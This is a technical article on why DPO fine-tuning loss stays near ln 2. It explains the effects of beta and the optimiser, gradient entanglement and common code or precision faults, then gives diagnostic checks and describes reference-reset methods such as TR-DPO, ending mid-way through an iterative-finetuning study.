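Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients. If all gradients become ten times smaller, the divisor does too, and the step stays the same, so β no longer affects how fast Δ grows. The margin is still β times Δ, so it grows in proportion to β instead of β².

The measurements on Qwen3-4B allow a rough estimate of how much the first Adam step raises the margin. That step moves each weight by about the full learning rate in whichever direction raises Δ, so Δ rises by the learning rate times the sum of the absolute entries of d. Kruzhilov's runs had 33 million trainable weights, and the absolute entries of d averaged about 0.0165. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which Hugging Face gives as TRL's default for DPO, Δ would rise by about 0.54. The margin would then be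 0.054 at β = 0.1 and 0.0054 at β = 0.01, which is a tenfold difference, compared with a hundredfold difference under SGD. Later steps raise Δ by less because Adam averages gradients from recent batches, which partly disagree.

Gradient clipping can similarly hide the effect of β. In the SGD example above, the gradient has a length of 12.5 at β = 0.1 and 1.25 at β = 0.01. Clipping at 1.0 would shorten both to 1.0, so Δ would rise by 0.05 in either case.

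Adam's compensation fails when β is extremely small. To avoid dividing by zero, Adam adds a small constant to the divisor, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch. Once the gradients are smaller than this constant, the steps shrink in proportion to β, as under SGD. Kruzhilov estimates the β at which Adam's step falls to half its normal size. It was 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ at the start of a Qwen3-4B run on UltraFeedback, and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for Mamba-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, on Anthropic's human preferences. Both values fell as the gradients grew. β is usually between 0.01 and 0.2, at least 900 times higher than either estimate.

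Kruzhilov also ran TRL's DPO trainer with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, for six epochs on UltraFeedback. At β = 10⁻⁶ and below, the loss stayed near ln 2 and the KL divergence from the reference stayed close to zero, while the run at β = 0.001 clearly learned. At such a small β, the loss would stay near ln 2 even if the policy had moved. The KL divergence shows that the policy hardly moved, but Adam's constant only partly explains this. Kruzhilov estimates that Adam would still have taken steps of about 60% of normal size at β = 10⁻⁶. The estimate uses one average over all weights, and weights with smaller gradients would slow down more, which may explain some of the remaining lack of movement.

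### How the two answers determine J

Write a for the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and b for that of the rejected answer's. Then d = a − b, and

J = |a|² + |b|² − 2(a · b)

The dot product a · b is large when both answers depend on the same weights in the same way. A change to the weights that makes one answer more likely also makes the other more likely, so the gap between them hardly changes.

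Yuan, Zeng and colleagues call this effect gradient entanglement in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024). They focus mainly on how it affects each answer separately. After one small step, the chosen answer's log-probability changes in proportion to |a|² − a · b, and the rejected answer's in proportion to a · b − |b|². Suppose a has length 10, b has length 12 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, so a · b = 108. The chosen answer's log-probability then falls by 8 units and the rejected answer's by 36. Both answers become less likely, but Δ still rises by 28. If the gradients were perpendicular, Δ would rise by 244, almost nine times as much.

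J is a squared length and can't be negative. A small enough step on a single pair therefore always raises that pair's margin, unless J is zero.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues measured cosines of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 between the two gradients on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries. They used Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B and found similar values under nine preference losses. If a and b are equally long, J is 2|a|² × (1 − cosine), so the margin grows five to ten times more slowly at these cosines than it would if the gradients were perpendicular.

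However, a high cosine doesn't by itself mean that J is small. If two answers open with the same sentence, that sentence adds the same vector to a and to b. The cosine goes up, but the vector cancels in a − b, so J doesn't change. Once the answers differ, even identical words have different contexts, so their gradients may be close without cancelling completely. Two answers that share most of their text have a small J because few positions contribute much to the difference. If the answers are identical, J is zero and no learning rate can move the margin.

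A smaller experiment by the same researchers shows where the difference comes from. They trained GPT-2 small to prefer the right sentiment label for a tweet. The answers ranged from the single word "Positive" or "Negative" to a whole sentence containing that word. With one-word answers, the cosine soon became negative. When identical words followed the label, the cosine was positive, and it increased with the length of the shared ending. Within the sentences, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical.

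For one-word answers and a network in which only the last layer learns, their formulas give a J of exactly twice the squared length of the network's internal state h, however many words the model considers equally likely. This fits the previous section's result that the reference model's probabilities don't affect how fast such a margin grows. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* works out an even simpler case, a policy that reweights the reference according to a fixed list of features of each answer. In that case, d is the difference between the two answers' feature lists, so J is zero when the answers have the same features, even if their wording differs.

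J also changes during training and varies a great deal between models and datasets. In Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 runs, the length of the batch-averaged d rose from about 250 to between 360 and 370 by the end of the first epoch, which roughly doubled J. At the start of the AdamW runs, the gradient norm divided by β was 89 for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and 3.4 for Mamba-2 on Anthropic's data. Since J depends on the square of this number, the same first SGD step would raise Δ nearly 700 times as much in the Qwen3-4B run. The two runs differ in architecture, data and the choice of trainable weights, so we can't attribute the gap to the pairs alone.

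These are also lengths of batch averages, which are small when the pairs in a batch push the model in different directions, even if each pair has a large J. For the same reason, a dataset can lack a signal even if no pair has near-identical answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that DPO has little to learn if the chosen and rejected answers come from nearly the same distribution. Two answers drawn from the same distribution can still be completely different texts, in which case the signal disappears only on average over many pairs.

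### The dead zone at very small β

Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 runs show that, at a fixed learning rate, lowering β lets the policy move further from the reference only down to a certain point. The table gives results on held-out pairs, with the margin calculated here as β times the average Δ.

| β | KL per token | Average Δ | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16.2 | 0.008 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28.1 | 0.028 |
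| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 0.24 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 21.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12.3 | 3.7 |

The policy moved furthest at β between 0.0025 and 0.003. With a larger β, the margin reaches a given size at a smaller Δ, so the weight on each pair falls sooner and the policy stays closer to the reference. Runs with a larger β still have large margins and don't look stuck. Only the runs at the top of the table look stuck. At β = 0.0005, the average margin after six epochs corresponds to a loss of about 0.689.

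Kruzhilov explains the pattern with a stopping tolerance τ. Updates to a pair become negligible once the slope of the loss, which has size βσ(−βΔ), falls below τ, so training effectively ends at

Δ = ln(β/τ − 1) / β

The slope is largest at the start, where it equals β/2. If β is at most 2τ, the slope never exceeds the tolerance τ, and the model predicts that the margin never leaves zero. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, the final Δ rises to a peak near β = 4.6τ and then falls. The observed peak gives τ ≈ 0.00060, and a fit to the whole curve of average Δ gives 0.00064. The dead zone would then end at β ≈ 0.0012.

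This describes one sweep and is not an independent test. Both estimates of τ come from the same runs, and the fit needed a free scaling factor of 0.35 because the formula predicts a much larger Δ than the average pair reached. The name "dead zone" is also too strong, since the run at β = 0.001 lies inside the zone but had a KL divergence of 0.35 per token, higher than the 0.29 measured at β = 0.02. Kruzhilov accepts that the zone isn't absolute and that τ combines random noise, learning-rate decay and the limited length of the run.

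The first-step formula suggests that the limited number of steps mattered most. The learning rate summed over all 9,078 steps was about 0.91. If J had stayed at 62,500, the formula would predict a total rise in Δ of 14 at β = 0.0005 and 28 at β = 0.001. The measured averages were 16.2 and 28.1. The close agreement is partly luck, because J changes during training and the measurements come from held-out pairs. Still, both runs seem to have moved at the normal speed for such a small β and had too few steps to go further.

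On this reading, the dead zone depends on the whole recipe, not just β. In Kruzhilov's model, too, τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate times J for a given level of noise, so doubling the learning rate halves the β at which the zone ends. The figure of 0.0012 comes from one model, one dataset and one learning rate. All the runs used models of at most 4 billion parameters and LoRA, which trains small added matrices without changing the original weights. The figure is also about eighty times below the common β of 0.1, and Adam removes most of the effect, so a plateau at β = 0.1 probably has another cause.

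For those who want a very small β, Kruzhilov proposes subtracting ln 2 from the loss and dividing by β. The slope at zero is then −½ for every β, and the loss starts at 0 instead of 0.693. With a matching learning rate, the new loss and standard DPO gave similar benchmark scores on HelpSteer3 over eight pairs of runs. The change doesn't affect the best policy and mainly makes the settings easier to choose. It also makes the loss more informative, since standard DPO runs with different β can have almost the same loss curve while their policies end at very different distances from the reference.

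### Learning rate, warm-up and number of steps

At ordinary values of β, a slow start more often comes from the learning rate and the number of steps. While the margins are small, the total movement depends roughly on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so more steps can make up for a low rate. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) used a rate of only 5 × 10⁻⁷ on Pythia-410M, a small model. But with 5,000 pairs, batches of four and at least five epochs, the model received over 6,000 updates, and the average gap between chosen and rejected answers grew by 14.45, which would be a margin of 1.4 at β = 0.1.

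Warm-up reduces the sum of the learning rates because the rate climbs from zero to its peak. The climb is usually linear, in which case the first half of warm-up contributes only a quarter of warm-up's total. The runs in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) had just 52 or 104 updates, 20 of them warm-up. With a linear climb, the first ten updates are equivalent to fewer than three at the full rate, so TRL's first log line would show almost no movement in the margin.

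Small datasets make this worse. One pass over 2,000 pairs in batches of 64 takes about 31 updates. If a user copies a 100-step warm-up from a larger run, the learning rate stays below a third of its peak, and the whole run is equivalent to about five updates at the full rate. The loss may well stay near 0.693 even if the data is excellent.

The learning rate that counts as too low varies across published sweeps. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO at β = 0.1 reached 73.7% accuracy on a test set of legal comparisons at the default learning rate. At 5 × 10⁻⁶ it reached only 70.5%, because three epochs were not enough, and at 5 × 10⁻⁵ the gradients became unstable on some pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) reports clearly better results from a relatively low rate and settled on 3 × 10⁻⁷ with β = 0.05.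 *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) tried rates between 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ on UltraFeedback with β = 0.01. For its own variant of DPO, 10⁻⁶ was best on Llama-3 8B and 2 × 10⁻⁷ on Mistral 7B.

Part of the disagreement may come from the number of trainable weights. Under Adam, the first rise in Δ is the learning rate times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of d. This sum has many more terms when all the weights are trained than when LoRA trains a fraction of a percent as many. The Llama and Mistral runs trained all the weights, so their learning rates can be far too low for LoRA.

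The learning rate doesn't always matter much. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a model to recognise paraphrases, with the correct label as the chosen answer and the wrong one as the rejected answer. At β = 0.2, the results varied little with the learning rate, and the lowest rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, did slightly better than the others. The model had already completed nine epochs of supervised training on the task, and DPO had 283,000 examples, so even the run at the lowest rate had plenty of steps.

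Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested a dense grid of learning rates and β values on models of several sizes from one family. The best learning rate changed with model size, and good settings for one dataset did not carry over to another. The settings with the lowest validation loss only weakly matched those with the best benchmark scores. So settings that worked elsewhere may still lead to a plateau, and the learning rate that moves the loss away from ln 2 fastest may not produce the best model.

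## Faults that hold the loss at ln 2 and how to find them

A run can also stay at ln 2 because of a mistake in the code or data preparation. The loss looks much the same for all of these mistakes, but they differ in other measurements. The table lists four faults, and its last row shows a learning rate that is too low, for comparison. The entries follow from the loss and gradient formulas, not from bug reports. The last column assumes that the same pairs are measured each time.

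| Fault | Loss | Gradient norm | Weights after an update | Log-probabilities of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and reference share weights | exactly ln 2 | above zero | changed | drift |
| No gradient reaches the trainable weights | exactly ln 2 | zero | unchanged | constant |
| Both answers identical in every pair | exactly ln 2 | zero | unchanged | constant |
| bfloat16 rounds the updates away | near ln 2 | above zero | mostly unchanged | nearly constant |
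| Learning rate too low | near ln 2 | above zero | changed very slightly | nearly constant |

Every margin is exactly zero in the first three rows. Hugging Face's definition of reward accuracy doesn't count ties as wins, so the accuracy in these rows is 0, not 0.5.

### A reference that moves with the policy

In Python, the line `ref_model = model` gives the same network a second name instead of copying it, so every update to the policy also updates the reference. The shortcut is tempting. On a course forum, Jorge asked in *#week3 lab* why a reinforcement learning exercise builds its reference model with a special copying function instead of assigning the model to a new name.

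When the policy and the reference model share weights, their gaps are always equal, so Δ is zero at every step. The policy still moves, because the code normally treats the reference log-probabilities as constants when it computes the gradient. The gradient is then the same as on the first step of a healthy run, and its weight σ(−m) stays at one half because the margin never grows.

With the previous section's figures for Qwen3-4B (SGD at a rate of 0.0002, β = 0.1, J = 62,500), a healthy run on one pair alone, with J constant, would widen the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities by about 24 in 100 steps. If the policy and reference share weights, the gap would widen by 62.5, but the logged margin would stay at zero. The change is visible in TRL's `logps/chosen` and `logps/rejected` columns, which hold the policy's own log-probabilities. If the code also lets gradients flow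 through the reference, the policy and reference contributions cancel and the gradient norm is zero.

LoRA runs usually have no separate reference model, so TRL computes the reference log-probabilities with the adapter (the small added matrices) switched off. A custom training loop that omits this step has the same fault. Libraries catch some of these mistakes. alvarobartt pointed out in *ref_model not needed in Fine_tune_a_Mistral_7b_model_with_DPO.ipynb* that a notebook for training Mistral 7B doesn't need a separate reference model. Another user replied that DPOTrainer raises a runtime error if given one, and that removing it fixes the problem. TRL can also update the reference on purpose, which is not a fault.

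A case from another method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), shows that a loss can stay fixed while the gradient is nonzero. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to one prompt with their group average. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user posted a log with a loss of 0.0 and a gradient norm of 0.098. According to a reply, the normalised scores in a group add up to zero, so only the KL term contributes to the loss. The KL divergence in the log was about 0.0004, and multiplying it by a β of 0.1 or less gives a number that rounds to zero at four decimals.

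The reply is also wrong to treat the non-zero gradient norm as proof that the weights were changing, because an update can still fail after the gradient is computed. The non-zero KL divergence is better evidence because it compares the policy with the reference directly.

### Weights that receive no gradient

When training continues from an existing adapter, the adapter's weights stay frozen unless it is loaded with `is_trainable=True`, as in Hugging Face's instructions. PyTorch normally raises an error if nothing in the loss requires a gradient, but some memory-saving setups mark the network's inputs as requiring one. The backward pass then runs without an error, but the gradient norm is zero and no weights change.

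Warnings are an unreliable sign of these faults. The GRPO log above also contains a warning that none of the inputs require gradients and that "Gradients will be None", but the run's gradient norm was clearly above zero.

A zero gradient on some of the weights can be normal. LoRA adds the product of two matrices to each original weight matrix, and one of the two usually starts at zero. The gradient of the other matrix is multiplied by this zero matrix, so it is zero on the first step and becomes non-zero once training changes the zero matrix. If both matrices start at zero, both gradients stay at zero.

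A related mistake is to create the optimiser and then replace the model with a new copy. The gradients then belong to the new weights, but the optimiser still holds the old ones, so the policy doesn't change even though the gradient norm may look normal.

### Answers that become identical

Trainers limit the combined number of tokens in a prompt and its answer, and they often cut off the end of text that exceeds the limit. If two answers differ only after the cut, the model receives the same text twice. If the prompt alone fills the limit, nothing remains of either answer. Hugging Face's documentation includes a pair from a dataset of code answers that both begin "Here is an example of a nested loop in Python". A cut soon after that sentence would remove the entire difference between them.

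A mask that wrongly excludes every answer token has the same effect. The mask marks which tokens count towards an answer's log-probability, so if none count, both answers have a log-probability of zero. Masking bugs are common enough that *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book of lessons from failed training runs, has a chapter on one that silently ruins supervised training.

The margin and gradient of an identical pair are exactly zero, whatever the learning rate or β. Usually only part of a dataset is affected. Suppose 60% of the pairs are identical after truncation, while the rest reach a loss of 0.50 and an accuracy of 80%. The log then shows

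- loss = 0.6 × 0.693 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.616
- accuracy = 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32

The model orders most of the usable pairs correctly, even though an accuracy of 0.32 looks worse than guessing. The ties are worth counting if a log shows an accuracy well below one half and a positive average margin.

The loss in this example is still clearly below ln 2. Even if truncation made the two responses identical in 95% of pairs, the average loss would fall to 0.683 once the other pairs reached 0.50. Truncation can therefore explain a completely flat run only if it affects almost every pair, or if the remaining pairs fail to train for another reason.

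### Updates that disappear in bfloat16

bfloat16 is a 16-bit number format that saves memory by keeping only eight significant binary digits. Between 1/128 and 1/64, the range that contains 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 2⁻¹⁴ apart, or about 0.000061. Take a weight of 0.01 and an update of 5 × 10⁻⁷:

- closest bfloat16 number to 0.01: 0.0100098
- after adding the update: 0.0100103
- closest bfloat16 number to the result: 0.0100098

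The weight hasn't changed. To reach the next number, the update would have to exceed half the spacing, about 0.00003, which is 61 times the update's actual size. Every repeated update starts from the same number and rounds back to it, so a million updates that should add up to 0.5 would leave the weight at 0.0100098. In 32-bit float32, numbers near 0.01 are only about 10⁻⁹ apart, and the same update moves the weight by more than 500 times that spacing.

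Adam's updates are about as large as the learning rate. At a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, they can change only bfloat16 weights smaller than about 0.00024 in magnitude. If a network's weights followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 1% of them would be that small. Rounding therefore slows training drastically but doesn't stop it, so the margins are tiny but not zero. LoRA suffers less at first because some of its weights start at zero, where bfloat16 can store very small numbers.

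A user can easily train with bfloat16 weights by accident. When given a model's name, TRL loads the weights in float32 by default. But if the user loads the model beforehand with version 5 of the Transformers library, the weights take the format set in the model's configuration, which is often bfloat16. The `bf16` option makes the trainer do most calculations in bfloat16, but weights loaded in float32 stay in float32, so small updates to them are not lost.

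There is little evidence from real DPO runs about the effect of rounding. *TRL/Original DPO*, an online report comparing 38 runs, found that the original DPO code with float32 and two full models did much better than TRL with LoRA and bfloat16. The two setups differ in code, number of trainable weights and number format, so rounding may have had little to do with the difference.

### Exact zeros and small noisy margins

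A loss of 0.6931 with margins of exactly zero points to a fault. Small positive and negative margins mean that the policy's output differs from the reference's, and the run may be learning slowly.

*mistral-sft-7b-dpo-qlora*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, is a real example of the second kind. On held-out pairs, its loss is 0.6936, its average margin is 0.0003 and its reward accuracy is 0.6875. Shared weights or missing gradients would have given a loss of 0.6931 and an accuracy of 0. The identity given earlier implies a spread term of about 0.0006 and a typical margin of about 0.07, over 200 times the average. The margins therefore vary widely between pairs and nearly cancel when averaged.

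Small nonzero margins may not reflect learning. Rounding differences between the policy and the reference model, summed over a hundred tokens or more, can produce them even when the policy hasn't changed. This noise is unrelated to the preference labels, so it should give an accuracy near 0.5 over many pairs.

An accuracy of 0.6875 is more convincing when it comes from more pairs. Getting at least 11 of 16 pairs right happens by luck about one time in ten, but 1,375 of 2,000 would be too many to attribute to luck. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500. A simple control is to compute the untrained policy's margins on the same pairs. If they are as widely spread as the trained policy's, the spread comes from the arithmetic.

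### Scoring a trained model the wrong way

Sometimes training has worked but the evaluation doesn't show it. yavuz-ai, a developer on Hugging Face, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with LoRA and DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tested it on 500 others. The first evaluation measured how often the model gave the chosen answer a higher log-probability than the rejected one. The score was 0.498, no better than chance. yavuz-ai then scored the same checkpoint by implicit reward and got 0.666. With 500 pairs, the standard error of a score near 0.5 is about 0.022, so 0.666 is too far above 0.5 to be luck.

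yavuz-ai calls the first score a measurement bug, but it is a correct answer to a different question. It is the ranking accuracy, which Chen and colleagues found to be low in other finished models too. The mistake was to take it as a measure of what training had changed. To learn that from raw log-probabilities, yavuz-ai would also have needed the starting model's score on the same 500 pairs, and even this comparison would miss every pair whose gap moved without changing sign.

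yavuz-ai also writes that length cancels out of the implicit reward. It does so only in part. The reference model's low scores for long answers drop out, but the implicit reward is still a sum over tokens, so a long answer offers more places for the policy to differ. Averaging the log-probabilities per token gave an accuracy of 0.592, between the other two.

The reported average margin is +6.30, calculated without β. At the run's β of 0.1, TRL would log this as 0.63, far from the zero margin of a run stuck at ln 2. The margins are therefore worth checking before investigating a disappointing DPO evaluation.

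### The checks in order

The checks below go from cheap to expensive. The first three need only one small batch, which should stay the same throughout.

1. Compute the loss before any update, with six decimals. It should be 0.693147. A clearly different value means that the reference is not the starting policy, that dropout is active or that the two models run in different number formats. The right value rules out these problems but none of the faults in the table. To test for shared weights, add a little random noise to the policy's weights and compute the loss again. If it is still exactly ln 2, either the reference has moved too or the answers are identical. Restore the weights afterwards.

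2. Look at the gradient norm. If it is exactly zero, no gradient is reaching the trainable weights, the answers are identical or the gradient is also flowing through a shared reference. Any other value rules these out for the batch as a whole, though single pairs may still contribute nothing. There is no normal size to compare it with. In two of Kruzhilov's runs, it would have started at about 9 and 0.3 with β at 0.1.

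3. Save the trainable weights, make one update and count how many have changed. Use the peak learning rate for this, because a linear warm-up can begin at exactly zero. If the gradient is non-zero but no weight changes, the optimiser is holding other weights or rounding has removed the update. If about 1% change, rounding is the likely cause. Hugging Face tests its own DPO trainer in a similar way, with a tiny model and an enormous learning rate of 0.9, and requires every non-zero weight tensor to change. That test doesn't require the loss to fall, so a run with shared weights could pass it.

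4. Compare the tokens of the two answers in every pair, after truncation and masking. This needs no model and takes little time even for a large dataset. The share of identical pairs is also the share that can never leave ln 2. Turning a few dozen of the remaining pairs back into text shows whether the part that made one answer better is still there.

5. Train on eight pairs, over and over, at ten to a hundred times the normal learning rate and without warm-up. Karpathy (2019), in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, recommends this for neural networks in general, with as few as two examples, and treats a failure to reach the lowest possible loss as proof of a bug. For DPO that loss is zero.

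The eight pairs should have different prompts, so that no two labels contradict each other, and should include some of the longest examples, which truncation damages most. By the previous section's estimate for Qwen3-4B with LoRA and β = 0.1, one Adam step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ would raise the margin to about 0.54 and lower the loss to 0.46, so the loss in a working setup should move away from ln 2 within a few steps. If the loss rises sharply instead, the margins can still move, but the learning rate should be lowered.

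If the loss falls close to zero, then the policy and reference are separate, gradients reach the weights, and the two answers in each of the eight pairs still differ. But the labels may be wrong, since a model can memorise eight swapped labels just as easily as correct ones.

Even if the test succeeds at a high learning rate, rounding may still be the fault in the real run. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, an update is large enough to change a bfloat16 weight of 0.01, but the real run's smaller updates may be rounded away. The test should therefore be repeated at the real run's learning rate, once with the weights in bfloat16 and once in float32. If the loss falls only in float32, rounding was keeping it at ln 2. If it stays flat in both, the learning rate is too low for that number of steps.

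## Runs whose loss stays near ln 2 while the model changes

Most of the faults in the previous section keep the loss at ln 2 by preventing the policy from changing. But even when the code is correct, the policy can change a lot while the loss stays close to ln 2. This can happen when β is very small or when the reference model follows the policy during training.

### Small β and the size of the loss

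The DPO loss depends on β and Δ only through their product. If Δ is 5 for a pair, training has changed the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers by a factor of about 150. The pair's loss is 0.474 with β = 0.1, but 0.691 with β = 0.001, which is hard to tell from ln 2 (0.693) on a chart.

Kruzhilov tested how much a model can change without the loss showing it by running DPO twice on the same model and data, once with a smaller β and a learning rate raised by the same factor. Under SGD, this makes Δ grow equally fast in both runs at first. The run with the larger β has larger margins early on, so its gradients shrink sooner. The model in the other run keeps changing until its margins catch up, which takes a larger Δ. The table shows four such comparisons after six epochs, with the smaller β first.

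| Model and data | β | Validation loss | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.521 and 0.522 | 0.814 and 0.278 |
| Qwen3-4B, HelpSteer3 | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.583 and 0.585 | 0.085 and 0.008 |
| Ministral-3B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.662 and 0.659 | 0.721 and 0.116 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Anthropic's preferences | 0.005 and 0.015 | 0.661 and 0.659 | 4.06 and 1.33 |

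The losses in each row are almost equal, but the KL divergence from the reference differs by a factor of about 3 in the first row, 10 in the second, 6 in the third and 3 in the last. Kruzhilov's plots show that the loss curves nearly coincide after the early phase in the first three rows. In the last row they were up to 0.03 apart in earlier epochs, so the close match at the end is partly luck.

The two UltraFeedback runs with Qwen3-4B also behave differently, and the one that changed more scored lower. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the run with β = 0.02 won 62.4% of comparisons after a correction for length. The run with β = 0.01 moved about three times as far by KL divergence but won only 48.6%. It also did slightly worse on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions.

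None of these runs plateaued at ln 2 (0.693), and the losses in the first two rows are far below it. The Ministral run with β = 0.01 came closer. After one epoch, its validation loss was 0.678, only 0.015 below ln 2, but its KL divergence was already 0.304 per token, more than the β = 0.02 run in the first row reached in six epochs. Similarly, the β = 0.001 run in the earlier HelpSteer3 sweep had a KL divergence of 0.35 and an average margin that corresponds to a loss of about 0.68.

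At β = 0 the standard loss is −ln σ(0), which is ln 2 however far the policy moves. Its gradient is zero, so it can't train a policy, but it can be computed for one trained in another way. Kruzhilov computed it on HelpSteer3 for runs trained on a modified loss. The runs at β = 0 and β = 0.002 learned most aggressively and separated the chosen from the rejected answers best. Yet the standard validation loss stayed at exactly ln 2 for the run at β = 0 and was lowest for the run at β = 0.015, which had changed comparatively little.

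A flat loss at a tiny β can also mean that the policy hardly moved, as in the AdamW runs described earlier. The KL divergence distinguishes these runs from the ones above, but it is usually an estimate from sampled text, so small values are unreliable. One of the HelpSteer3 measurements was −0.0033, although a true KL divergence can't be negative.

### A loss that shows the movement

The modified loss is the centred loss, Kruzhilov's proposal from earlier to subtract ln 2 and divide by β:

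centred loss = (1/β) ln( (1 + exp(−βΔ)) / 2 ) = (DPO loss − ln 2) / β

When βΔ is small, the result is close to −Δ/2. For a pair with Δ = 5, the two losses compare as follows.

| β | Margin | DPO loss | Centred loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.474 | −2.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.668 | −2.47 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.691 | −2.50 |

In the last row, the DPO loss has almost returned to its starting value, while the centred loss is close to −2.5, which is −Δ/2.

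Kruzhilov also trained on UltraFeedback with the centred loss, using the same two values of β. In three-epoch runs, the training loss ended at −17.5 for β = 0.01 and −9.0 for β = 0.02, so the two runs are easy to tell apart. These values correspond to standard losses of 0.518 and 0.513. The centred loss doesn't close the gap in quality. With matching learning rates, the six-epoch models won 49.4% and 63.4% of the AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, close to the results with standard DPO.

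As β approaches zero, the centred loss approaches −Δ/2, which Kruzhilov used as the loss for the run at β = 0. That run was less stable than the others. Its loss has no lower limit, and the gradient doesn't weaken on pairs that the policy already separates widely. For any positive β, the centred loss can't fall below −ln 2/β, which is −6.9 for β = 0.1 and −693 for β = 0.001.

The centred loss can be calculated from an old log if the log has enough decimals. At β = 0.001, a logged loss of 0.693 could be rounded from anything between 0.6925 and 0.6935, so the centred loss could be anywhere from −0.65 to +0.35. Rounding could therefore hide an average Δ of 1.3. Six decimals are enough to avoid this problem.

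The centred loss can also miss large changes in the model. It responds mainly to the average Δ, so movement unrelated to the labels hardly affects it when β is small. If Δ is +10 on half the pairs and −10 on the other half, the centred loss at β = 0.001 is only 0.0125, even though the probability ratio has changed by a factor of 22,000 on every pair. The KL divergence is still needed to detect such movement.

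To compare runs with different β, Kruzhilov also calculates −ln σ(policy gap) on the validation pairs, a formula that omits both the reference model and β. In the HelpSteer3 sweep, this value was 13.9 at β = 0.0005 and 9.9 at β = 0.003. It measures how the policy ranks the answers, so its starting value depends on the model and the data. It therefore shows progress only when compared with the reference model's value on the same pairs.

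### A reference that follows the policy

The margins also return to zero, and the loss to ln 2, whenever the training code copies the policy's weights into the reference model. The policy keeps everything it has learned, but the logged margins then measure only how it has changed since the copy.

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) deliberately reset the reference model during training to reduce overoptimisation, in which answers get worse as the policy moves away from its starting point. When DPO makes both the chosen and the rejected answers less likely, the probability they lose goes to texts outside the dataset. The researchers suspected that this is hard to reverse once the margins have grown, because the loss is then nearly flat. Resetting the reference returns the weight on every pair to one half. Their method, TR-DPO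 (trust region DPO), has two versions.

- In a hard update, the policy replaces the reference every τ steps.
- In a soft update, the reference's weights after every step become α × the policy's weights + (1 − α) × the reference's old weights.

Hard updates give the loss curve a sawtooth shape. If Δ rises by 2 between updates and β is 0.05, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.644 and jumps back to 0.693 at each update, averaging about 0.669. One of the experiments made a single pass over 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs in batches of 128 with τ = 32, which gives about 478 steps and 14 updates. If Δ rose by 2 in each interval, it would reach 30 by the end when measured against the original reference. The loss against that reference would be 0.20, but the logged loss would never fall below 0.644.

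Soft updates keep the loss even closer to ln 2. Suppose the policy's gap on a pair grows by a steady amount d per step, and the gap changes roughly in proportion to the weights. The reference's gap then trails the policy's by

Δ = d × (1 − α)/α

With α = 0.6, this is two thirds of the growth from a single step. If d is 0.1 and β is 0.05, the logged margin settles at 0.0033 and the loss at 0.6915. After 1,000 steps, the policy's gap has grown by 100, but the loss is still 0.6915. These figures are calculated from the update rule, not measured in a TR-DPO log. They show that a working soft-update run should have a loss near ln 2 when the individual steps are small.

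The models in these experiments did change. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.3% with soft updates at α = 0.8 and 27.7% with hard updates at τ = 32, compared with 18.2% for ordinary DPO. They took the DPO figure from earlier work whose setup they had copied.

Updating the reference too often makes TR-DPO worse. With Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's preferences, TR-DPO at τ = 64 won 29.6% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 51.0%. At τ = 1,024 it won 42.8% and lost 34.6%. Training became unstable at α = 0.9 and at τ below 16. If α were 1, the reference would equal the policy at every step, as it does when the two share weights by mistake, and β would no longer slow the policy's movement away from its starting point.

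### Several rounds of DPO

Iterative DPO resets the reference less often. Developers train a model, collect new preference pairs, often using the new model's own answers, and start another round from the latest checkpoint. If that checkpoint is also the reference, each round begins at a loss of ln 2, but the changes to the model can add up across rounds.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied whether a trait grows stronger when a model trains on its own outputs. In their DPO experiments, they first gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trait, such as superstitious optimism ("lucky") or a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"). In every later cycle, the chosen answers came from the latest checkpoint and the rejected answers from the initial model. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100.

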